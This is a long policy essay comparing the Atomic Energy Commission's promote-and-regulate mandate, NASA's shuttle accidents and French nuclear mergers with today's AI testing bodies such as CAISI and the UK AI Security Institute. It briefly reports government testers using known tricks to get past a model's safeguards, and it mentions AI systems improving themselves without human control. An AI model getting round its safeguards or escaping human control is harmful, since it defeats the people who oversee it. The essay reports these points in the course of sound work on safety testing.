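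The commissioners voted three to one on 2 August to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

Vance's explanation is the clearest evidence that the commission's duty to promote nuclear power changed a decision. He accepted that the safety questions were open, but he thought the company would probably answer them and saw delay as a drawback. An agency that only regulated might have made the same decision, since the company still needed a second licence before it could load fuel, but it would have had no programme of its own to protect. The reactor got that licence, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release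 of radiation.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson settled for smaller reforms in 1957. He wrote the advisory committee into law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to the Price-Anderson Act, which the agency badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government accident cover for reactors to the $60 million that private insurers would provide.

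### The accident study

Walker writes that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and commercial promotion. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had four to five times as much work. The reactors were also getting much bigger. In the six years it took to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger ones.

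Larger reactors contain more radioactive material, which made an earlier accident study awkward for the AEC. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory had estimated for Congress that if a reactor lost its coolant and every safeguard failed, the accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC called such an accident extremely unlikely but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

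Congress's oversight committee asked for an update of WASH-740 in 1964, hoping for better news. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. To put the figures in context, the AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident. Using very little operating data, the contractor concluded that one was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. Another method gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per reactor-year, and the regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

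The AEC did not publish the update. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls this an eight-year cover-up that ended when the Union of Concerned Scientists filed a freedom-of-information request in 1973. Wellock says the update was unpublished but not secret. In both accounts, members of the public asked for it and the agency refused. The AEC had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because casualty figures without a credible probability can mislead, but it had published the 1957 study with the same defect. In 1957 an alarming figure supported the case for government insurance, whereas by 1965 it could only hurt sales.

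### The dispute over emergency cooling

If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because it keeps producing heat. Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped. In 1966 the advisory committee warned that the fuel of the new, larger reactors might melt through the floor. A task force agreed in 1967 that containment could fail. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency systems that flood the core with water, and nobody had tested them at near full scale.

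The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but weak management, a design change and a lack of money hampered the project. Walker and Wellock report that the agency moved funds from this and other safety research on existing reactors to the development of the fast breeder, over the complaints of its own safety staff and advisers. This is the most damaging item in the AEC's record because the agency cut funding for the research that would have answered the safety question, whereas reasonable people could differ over Vance's vote in 1956.

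In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments on emergency cooling with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had let the coolant escape. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that emergency cooling systems would fail, but the engineers had not expected the result, so it cast doubt on the methods they used to predict accidents.

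The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors for the first time. The agency also tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from its oversight committee. Utilities wanted faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim cooling standards that forced some plants to run at lower power.

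Scientists at the AEC's laboratories had doubts about the interim standards, and the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked them publicly. The agency began hearings in early 1972 that took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. When the Idaho reactor ran its first such test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted. The AEC's engineers had been largely right about the systems, although the agency could not demonstrate this in 1971.

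The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power also affected which harms it was willing to regulate. Warm cooling water that power stations returned to rivers could harm fish, but the agency said its legal powers covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. When members of Congress offered to widen those powers, the AEC objected unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. An agency with no stake in nuclear sales would have had no reason to object on those grounds.

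### One committee for the whole subject

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the 1946 Act. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. According to Walker, it was the AEC's sole overseer, received every atomic energy bill, and was the only joint committee that could send bills to both houses. The law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed".

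The committee could be a tough overseer, as Anderson's reforms showed, but it wanted reactors even more than the AEC did. In 1956 two of its members proposed that the government itself build six pilot plants, each with a different design, and the bill narrowly failed. In the early 1970s, as the emergency cooling results came in, the committee was pressing for quicker licences and a breeder reactor. It punished the AEC for hiding things but never seriously asked whether the programme should slow down, and no other committee was in a position to.

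The Joint Committee's monopoly lasted until about 1970, when new environmental laws brought other committees into the subject. By 1972, Wellock notes, even some of its members were interested in breaking up the AEC. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission named it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* reported that the commission liked the committee's concentration of power and expertise. A senior Republican aide replied that the committee had not been very effective and that nobody wants to serve on joint committees.

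Several Democratic senators now want a single committee for AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported Ben Ray Luján's proposal in September. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, describes a body with subpoena power that would recommend legislation and study how to set safeguards while keeping the American lead. On 19 November John Hickenlooper wrote to the two contenders for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to consider a committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The letter also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that make themselves more capable without human control.

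The proposed committee's mandate resembles the Joint Committee's, but its powers would be much weaker. The Joint Committee's enthusiasm did harm because nobody else in Congress had the standing to disagree. Many committees already handle AI, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group concluded that it doesn't fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. Senate Commerce alone oversees the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the standards institute that houses the government's AI testers, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026). A select committee working alongside the existing ones could hardly monopolise the subject. It is more likely to resemble today's joint committees, which Roll Call says play almost no part in legislation.

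The committee's party balance deserves more attention. The 1946 Act limited the majority party's share of committee seats, and Luján and Gallego both ask for a bipartisan committee. Hickenlooper's letter does not mention party balance, and presents the committee partly as a way to make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. If the committee were set up on those terms, half the Senate would have reason to ignore the body overseeing the testing agencies.

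### The case for the AEC

Accounts of the AEC's double mandate usually omit what the agency achieved. When Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the government or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had to hire from the agency it was meant to check. By 1962, six sizeable power reactors were running, two of them without subsidy. In 1967, nuclear plants made up 49% of the generating capacity that utilities ordered.

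The AEC also tried to tighten some rules despite its double mandate. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactive liquid it allowed, and in June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. Much of the evidence that embarrassed the agency came from its own laboratories, including the Brookhaven casualty figures and the Idaho cooling experiments. Walker and Wellock credit it with 20 years of "conscientious regulation" but note that it left safety questions unresolved.

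In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommend the 1954 Act's framework for AI. They argue that a country facing a great-power rival needs one clear set of federal rules that encourages commercial development, and they credit the Act with letting America innovate and lead safely for generations. But the AEC combined promotion and regulation for only 20 of those years, and the NRC has regulated without a duty to promote for more than 50. The record therefore supports having a single federal regulator, but gives little support for having that regulator also promote the industry.

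A better argument for combining promotion with regulation is that promotion encourages cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency both helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them, and states that benefit from its help have a reason to let its inspectors in. Law and Ho (2023) ask what AI governance can learn from this dual mission in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*. Similarly, a company will more readily give an AI testing body voluntary access to an unreleased model if the body's engineers help it fix security holes. The AEC did not need to promote nuclear power to gain this kind of cooperation, because after 1954 nobody could legally operate a private reactor without its licence.

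### What the split changed

By the early 1970s the AEC had lost public trust. In 1971 a federal appeals court said that the agency's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that year, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political and commercial battles. He changed the agency's attitude without a new statute, though critics continued to attack its two roles.

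The final push to split the AEC came after the 1973 oil embargo, when Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants faster. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a stricter regulator. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave both sides a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in January 1975. The new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development work.

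Walker and Wellock say that after the AEC was split, the NRC's safety judgements were less likely to be overridden to promote development. That was the main thing the split could achieve, and it could not change what the engineers believed. The NRC inherited the AEC's staff and its assumption that a serious accident would begin with a large broken pipe, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve.

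The double mandate also survived in the weapons program, where it was least visible. The development agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, remained responsible for safety at most of its own weapons plants and laboratories. The department is still cleaning up contamination at Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington state.

Critics of the NRC say that the split replaced a regulator too eager to approve reactors with one that gains nothing from approving them. No reactor whose owner first applied after the NRC opened began operating until 2023, when Vogtle 3 started up in Georgia. Much of this delay had other causes, as growth in electricity demand slowed, construction costs rose and utilities stopped ordering plants in 1978. Licensing had also slowed before the split. Under the AEC, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than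 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. But the complaint has enough truth that Congress passed a bipartisan law in 2024 to make the NRC work faster.

### Why agencies neglect what they cannot count

The legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies with several goals will do badly on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Outsiders can't see success on the hard-to-measure goal, so they don't reward it, and officials put their effort where the rewards are. This theory fits both the AEC's failures and the later complaints.

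The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the same problem for employees in 1991. If a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage.

The AEC's measurable task was getting reactors built. Congress and the industry could count orders, permits and months of delay, but nobody could count the accidents that caution had prevented. Biber's theory predicts that the agency would neglect safety where it meant fewer reactors or more delay, as happened with the Idaho tests. It doesn't predict neglect where safety was cheap or easy to measure. Radiation releases were cheap to limit and easy to measure, and the AEC regulated them fairly strictly.

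One remedy is to make safety measurable, but estimates based on little data can be falsely precise. General Electric told the AEC that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should were less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a full study of accident probabilities. The study's summary claimed too much, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement in 1979, although Wellock says the study had correctly identified weaknesses behind the Three Mile Island accident.

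Splitting the agency removes the conflict between promotion and regulation, but a regulator responsible only for safety has reason to be too cautious. It gets the blame for an accident and no credit for a plant that runs well, so its safest course is to ask for another study. That doesn't make the split a mistake, because excess caution is easier to notice than neglected safety research. Applicants see the delays and complain to Congress, whereas neglected research may stay hidden until an accident.

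### The mandates of AI bodies

The main American bill on the government's AI testing centre, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would write a double mandate into law. *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, describes a version that would authorise the centre to help "accelerate groundbreaking AI innovation", develop governance standards and promote partnerships with business and universities. The combination predates the Trump administration's emphasis on winning the AI race. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* describes an earlier version that linked the goal of American leadership to the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute.

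The bill's duty to develop standards and partnerships creates little conflict, because companies and the public both benefit from a shared way of testing models. The duty to accelerate conflicts with testing, because a test that finds a problem slows a release. Officials can count partnerships and the days a model spends in testing, but not the disasters that a careful test prevented. By Biber's reasoning, testing would therefore suffer when the two conflict, even if everyone at the centre cared about safety. The Super Intelligence Force's two tasks conflict in the same way.

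The centre, now called CAISSI, doesn't license anything, so it can't repeat the AEC's mistake with the breeder permit. It could more easily repeat the AEC's handling of the 1965 accident study, when an agency responsible for an industry's growth had an alarming result and no duty to publish it. CAISSI has already stopped publishing its reports. Its budget is also small, so a director under pressure to show progress on innovation could cut testing without anyone outside noticing, much as the AEC took money from the Idaho reactor.

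Anderson's 1957 reforms are a useful precedent because they did some good even though they left the double mandate in place. The advisory committee whose reports he made public warned about containment in 1966. But it had no say over the research budget, and its complaints about the Idaho project did not restore the funding. An AI law modelled on these reforms would need to require publication of test results, except for dangerous details, and set aside money that the centre could spend only on testing. Anderson got his reforms past a reluctant agency by attaching them to a bill it wanted. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the centre a firm basis in law, offers a similar opportunity.

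## How an agency gets and keeps technical expertise

Setting aside money for tests helps only if an agency has people who can run them. The agency also needs access to models before release, computers secure enough to hold them, and enough standing that decision-makers act on the results. The American testing centre has had able staff but little influence over the government's biggest AI decisions this year.

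### What a test takes

The centre's first published tests show what the work involves. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the agreements of August 2024, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release. That November the centre published a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which its staff compared the model with three others on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also used publicly known tricks to get round the model's safeguards, and it answered requests it should have refused.

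The biology questions need people who know which steps of a laboratory procedure beginners tend to fail at. The hacking tests need security engineers. Other engineers must build the software that lets the model act as an agent, because a poorly built setup can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Testers can do much of this work over a connection to the developer's computers. Some tests require the model weights, and then the agency has to protect a file that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to enlarge the American centre, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, a tiny fraction of what companies use for training. Security is much harder to get than the chips. The proposal calls for a core facility with no outside network connection,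 and it cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI laboratory could keep out a determined state.

Standing takes the longest to acquire. Since 2017 the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by accuracy. No company has to obey NIST, but buyers use the rankings. A tester whose findings are secret can't build a public reputation this way, so it depends much more on officials who are willing to listen.

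### Hiring, borrowing and contracting

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often receive twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Many also own shares in AI companies, which complicates government employment.

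Britain's AISI has shown that hiring speed matters too. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that specialist candidates expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission can grant exceptions. It let the institute hire small groups of specialists under a single approval. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its hires. The commission later extended the arrangement to other organisations.

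Many of these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the institute filled its head of testing post for 24 months. A fixed term makes it easier to attract someone who plans to return to a company or university, but the institute must replace that person's knowledge every couple of years. Secondment, in which an expert works for the agency while still employed elsewhere, has the same weakness. It brings in people with very recent knowledge of the industry, but their loyalties may be divided.

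A government can also pay somebody else to run a laboratory. American agencies sponsor dozens of federally funded research centres, which universities, companies or nonprofits manage under long contracts. The laboratory proposal would have the Commerce Department sponsor one for AI, so that the laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department centre of this kind, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

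Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. The proposal also reports complaints that the Energy Department micromanages its laboratories and that some centres drift from their original purpose. Federal rules require the sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work, so a contractor can add to an agency's own experts but can't replace them. NASA's history shows the risk of letting an agency's own expertise weaken.

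### NASA and its contractors

Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration in July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency is independent in that it sits outside the departments. The president appoints its administrator, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them at will.

NASA got most of its early experts by absorbing whole institutions. It opened in October 1958 with about 8,000 people from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had run government research laboratories for decades. In December it took over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from the Army, and the California Institute of Technology still manages it for NASA. In 1960 NASA took over the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, which became the core of the Marshall Space Flight Center. An AI agency can't easily copy this, because the largest teams of frontier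 AI engineers work for companies.

Contractors did most of the work on the Moon programme. In 1965 NASA had about 34,000 employees and more than 370,000 contract workers. But NASA's engineers knew the hardware well enough to challenge a supplier, partly because they built some of it. The Marshall Space Flight Center made the first stages of the early Saturn I rockets before Chrysler took over production.

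NASA's own workforce fell by about a third after the Moon landings. In 1996 the agency handed the daily running of the space shuttle to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of its largest contractors. NASA's engineers inspected less of the work themselves and relied more on data about the contractor's performance, a change NASA called moving from "oversight" to "insight". Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 to about 17,500. In 2025, nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 employees accepted the Trump administration's offers to leave.

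NASA also had two fatal shuttle accidents, and the official inquiries into them show how a technical agency can ignore its own experts.

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

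A presidential commission under William Rogers concluded that, to accommodate NASA, a major customer, Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice against launching Challenger. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission also found that NASA's goal of 24 flights a year by 1990, up from nine in 1985, strained the whole programme.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to NASA's discussion with Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, the night before the launch. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the shuttle's hardware. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a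 shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The second was *Columbia*. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

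The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The agency had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had distributed a screensaver counting down to that date. After *Challenger*, NASA had created a safety office reporting to the administrator, as the Rogers commission recommended. But the shuttle programme still paid for the safety staff who worked on it, so the board found that NASA had not met the intent of the recommendation. During *Columbia*'s flight, safety staff attended the important meetings but said little.

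The board recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of its models was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. Hiring from outside therefore did not cause the accidents by itself, because the Air Force's outside experts had a duty to raise problems, whereas Thiokol was a supplier trying to please its customer.

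These cases bear directly on bodies that run missions, and only indirectly on regulators. NASA, like India's space department, builds and flies spacecraft, but it does not license the private space industry. A 1984 law gave the Transportation Department the job of licensing commercial launches, and in 1995 the department moved that work to an office in the Federal Aviation Administration. The office mainly protects people and property on the ground. Under the 1984 law, the department also promotes commercial launches, which gives it a modest double mandate. NASA sets safety requirements for private spacecraft that carry its astronauts, such as SpaceX's Crew Dragon, but it does so as a customer.

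CAISI, the American testing centre, has no launch date to meet, so it is less exposed to schedule pressure than NASA's safety staff were, provided that the officials it answers to have no launch date either.

### The American and British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, or about $89 million. ABC News puts CAISI's at $10 million, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for this year because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News therefore calls the British institute about eight times larger, and Transformer almost six times.

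| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress, plus the loan | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff, besides policy and operations staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements; more than 30 models tested |
| Leadership | Acting director, who also runs NIST | A director, and a vice-chair who advises the prime minister's taskforce |

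The figure for extra British funding comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the number of models tested comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026). The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not have to build its own.

CAISI is small, but its technical staff have a strong reputation in Washington, according to Transformer, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Keeping such people is harder. In March 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre was inviting AI experts to apply. By the end of September, NIST (2026) listed both the centre's frontier assessment team and its partnerships team as not hiring. ABC News reports departures,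 and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would work for the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Because the centre is so small, losing three senior people to the White House could damage it as much as losing them to OpenAI.

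CAISI depends on companies' goodwill as much as AISI does. It added agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft to its two from 2024, but the Commerce Department removed the web page describing them in May 2026 without explanation. Britain's access also depended on Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October, The Straits Times reported the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A British law requiring access would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, though they would still have to choose between the two governments' instructions.

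The two bodies differ most in their influence on political leaders. In mid-2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested them days before they went offline, but that its findings had little effect. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president shaped the decision. In Britain, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the prime minister reading aloud to MPs from the institute's letter on 30 November, before he proposed four principles for controlling AI. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside their laboratories. The institute sits in an ordinary department and had no power to make him listen.

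CAISSI has also lost some of the standing it gained from publishing. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, arguing that its open findings help American researchers and have exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre has still published some work. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first reports of the publishing halt. But if the centre reports faults in Chinese models and not in American ones, it will have trouble persuading other governments that its tests are neutral.

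### Plans to enlarge the American centre

The most modest plan is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June. It would put the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to authorise. Even then, the centre would have less than a quarter of the British institute's regular budget. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

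The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. The draft stalled because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments, because the Commerce Department's main job is economic growth.

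The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a larger centre, CAISI+, that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, special hiring powers and a secure computing facility. The centre would stay in the Commerce Department, but its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing. This would give the centre direct access to the president without giving the White House control of its budget and staff.

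IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the same plan, adds a proposal to exempt companies' sensitive commercial information from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would share more with this exemption. It should cover trade secrets but not test results, because publishing those results could earn the centre public trust.

### Does scarce expertise justify one agency?

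Advocates of a single AI agency often make three claims that are each true up to a point: people who can test frontier models are scarce, they work best together, and the regulators of medicine, banking and transport cannot each hire a team of them.

Technical experts are hard to hire at government salaries. The British department told the Civil Service Commission that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. It was asking for an exemption, so it had reason to stress the shortage, but the American pay figures also suggest one. Still, the British institute hired more than 100 technical staff in under three years while paying less than industry. An agency's ability to recruit depends heavily on quick hiring, interesting work and access to unreleased models. The shortage also makes it risky to rely on one team, because if that team loses its leaders, as CAISSI has this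 year, there is no second team to take over.

There is good evidence that testers benefit from working together. Transformer found that the system cards, or safety documents, that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Money and access could explain much of that gap, so it is weak evidence about team size alone. Contact between experts and managers may also not be enough. At NASA, the engineers who understood the booster seals were already in contact with the managers who ran the launch, and their warning still didn't reach the top.

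Some expertise also can't move to a single civilian office. The classified hacking tests under Order 14409 depend on the NSA's secret knowledge of real attacks. Budd asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISSI work together, which needs no merger. Agencies can share methods more easily than staff. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use it, including the American one.

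The most convincing claim is that sectoral regulators can't each hire such a team. If Britain split its institute's technical staff among a dozen regulators, each would get about eight people, too few to cover biology, hacking and the behaviour of agents. But most regulators don't need to do this work. A medicines regulator has to know whether a model gives safe advice to patients, and it already employs people who understand clinics. It also needs the central testers' results and a few staff who can interpret them. For years, the American launch-licensing office similarly drew on safety analyses from the military's launch ranges.

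Together, the premises support one shared body for measuring models. They offer little guidance on who should write the rules or stop a release, and they don't require the testers to report to the head of government. The British institute did most of its hiring after it moved into a department.

### Should the experts also decide?

France recently had to decide whether to merge its nuclear experts with its regulator. Until 2025, the Nuclear Safety Authority, with about 500 staff, made the decisions on reactors, while the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety, with about 1,700, assessed the technical evidence and did research. The institute's core had been part of the French atomic energy commission, which developed reactors, until the government made it a separate body in the early 2000s.

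In February 2023 the French government proposed merging its nuclear safety regulator with the institute that gave it technical advice. President Emmanuel Macron had announced a new round of reactor building, and ministers wanted a single body that could handle the applications faster. Supporters also argued that a larger authority could offer experts better careers, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already did both jobs. The National Assembly rejected the proposal that spring, but Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the new Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection opened on 1 January 2025.

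The institute's unions fought the plan, arguing that separation let the public see what the experts had advised and whether the regulator had followed it. In a merged body the experts work for the people who make the decision, and they may learn to avoid inconvenient conclusions. The unions also expected the reorganisation to drive out experienced staff just as the workload grew.

Parliament accepted part of the criticism. The merger law requires the authority to separate the assessment of a case from the decision on it, but leaves much of the detail to the authority's internal rules. Such a separation can stop a decision-maker from rewriting an assessment, but it gives less protection to an expert whose promotion depends on the same management.

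Other countries have merged technical bodies into their regulators for the opposite reason. In 2014 Japan moved its nuclear technical organisation into its new regulator because, after the Fukushima accident, it wanted the people making decisions to understand reactors better. A regulator with few experts of its own can depend too much on the companies it regulates. This is a good argument for merging, and it would apply strongly to AI, where the companies know far more than any government.

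The French merger gave the experts and the regulator the same employer but kept the experts separate from the organisations that build and run reactors, which matters more. *Challenger*'s safety engineers worked for the people who had promised 24 flights a year. An AI regulator could employ its own testers without repeating that mistake, as long as nobody judged it by the number of models released. Britain has so far had AISI test models and ministers make the decisions, but no law requires the institute's advice to be public when ministers decide.

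## How regulators are captured, and what Japan's MITI shows

An agency that relies on companies for staff, information and access may come to serve them, a problem scholars call regulatory capture. Opponents of a single AI agency often predict that the companies would soon control it. This is hard to assess because people use "capture" for almost any decision that pleases an industry.

### What counts as capture

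In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture strictly, as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A single friendly ruling does not meet this definition, and neither does a rule that happens to suit companies.

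Proving capture under this definition takes three steps. The investigator must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that the account could be proved wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. Finally, they must show that the industry worked for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1956 permit for the breeder reactor near Detroit would probably fail the last step. The commissioners wanted the reactor for their own reasons, so the double mandate can explain their vote without capture.

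Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, also separates weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if the public still gains from a rule after subtracting the cost of running it and the losses from industry influence, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule. If a rule is worth $10 billion and costs $4 billion to run, influence that wastes $2 billion leaves a net gain of $4 billion, while influence that wastes $7 billion leaves the public worse off than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. If they are right, the risk of capture is a reason to design an AI agency carefully, but seldom a reason to go without one.

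Industry influence can also push toward either more regulation or less. In the older accounts, established companies want more regulation because it keeps newcomers out. In what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, companies want weaker rules or none, and he and Moss think this is now the more common kind.

### Jobs, information, money and outlook

Jobs are the most visible route to capture. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, and one who came from a company may still have friends and shares there. But the prospect of a company job can also make officials stricter, since companies also hire former officials who are known for being strict and know how a strict regulator thinks.

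Regulators' dependence on companies for information is harder to police. A regulator that can't test a company's claims has to accept many of them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, shows that in a very complex industry even a regulator with no sympathy for companies may make decisions that favour them. Those decisions may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation, so a series of rulings that favour industry does not prove capture.

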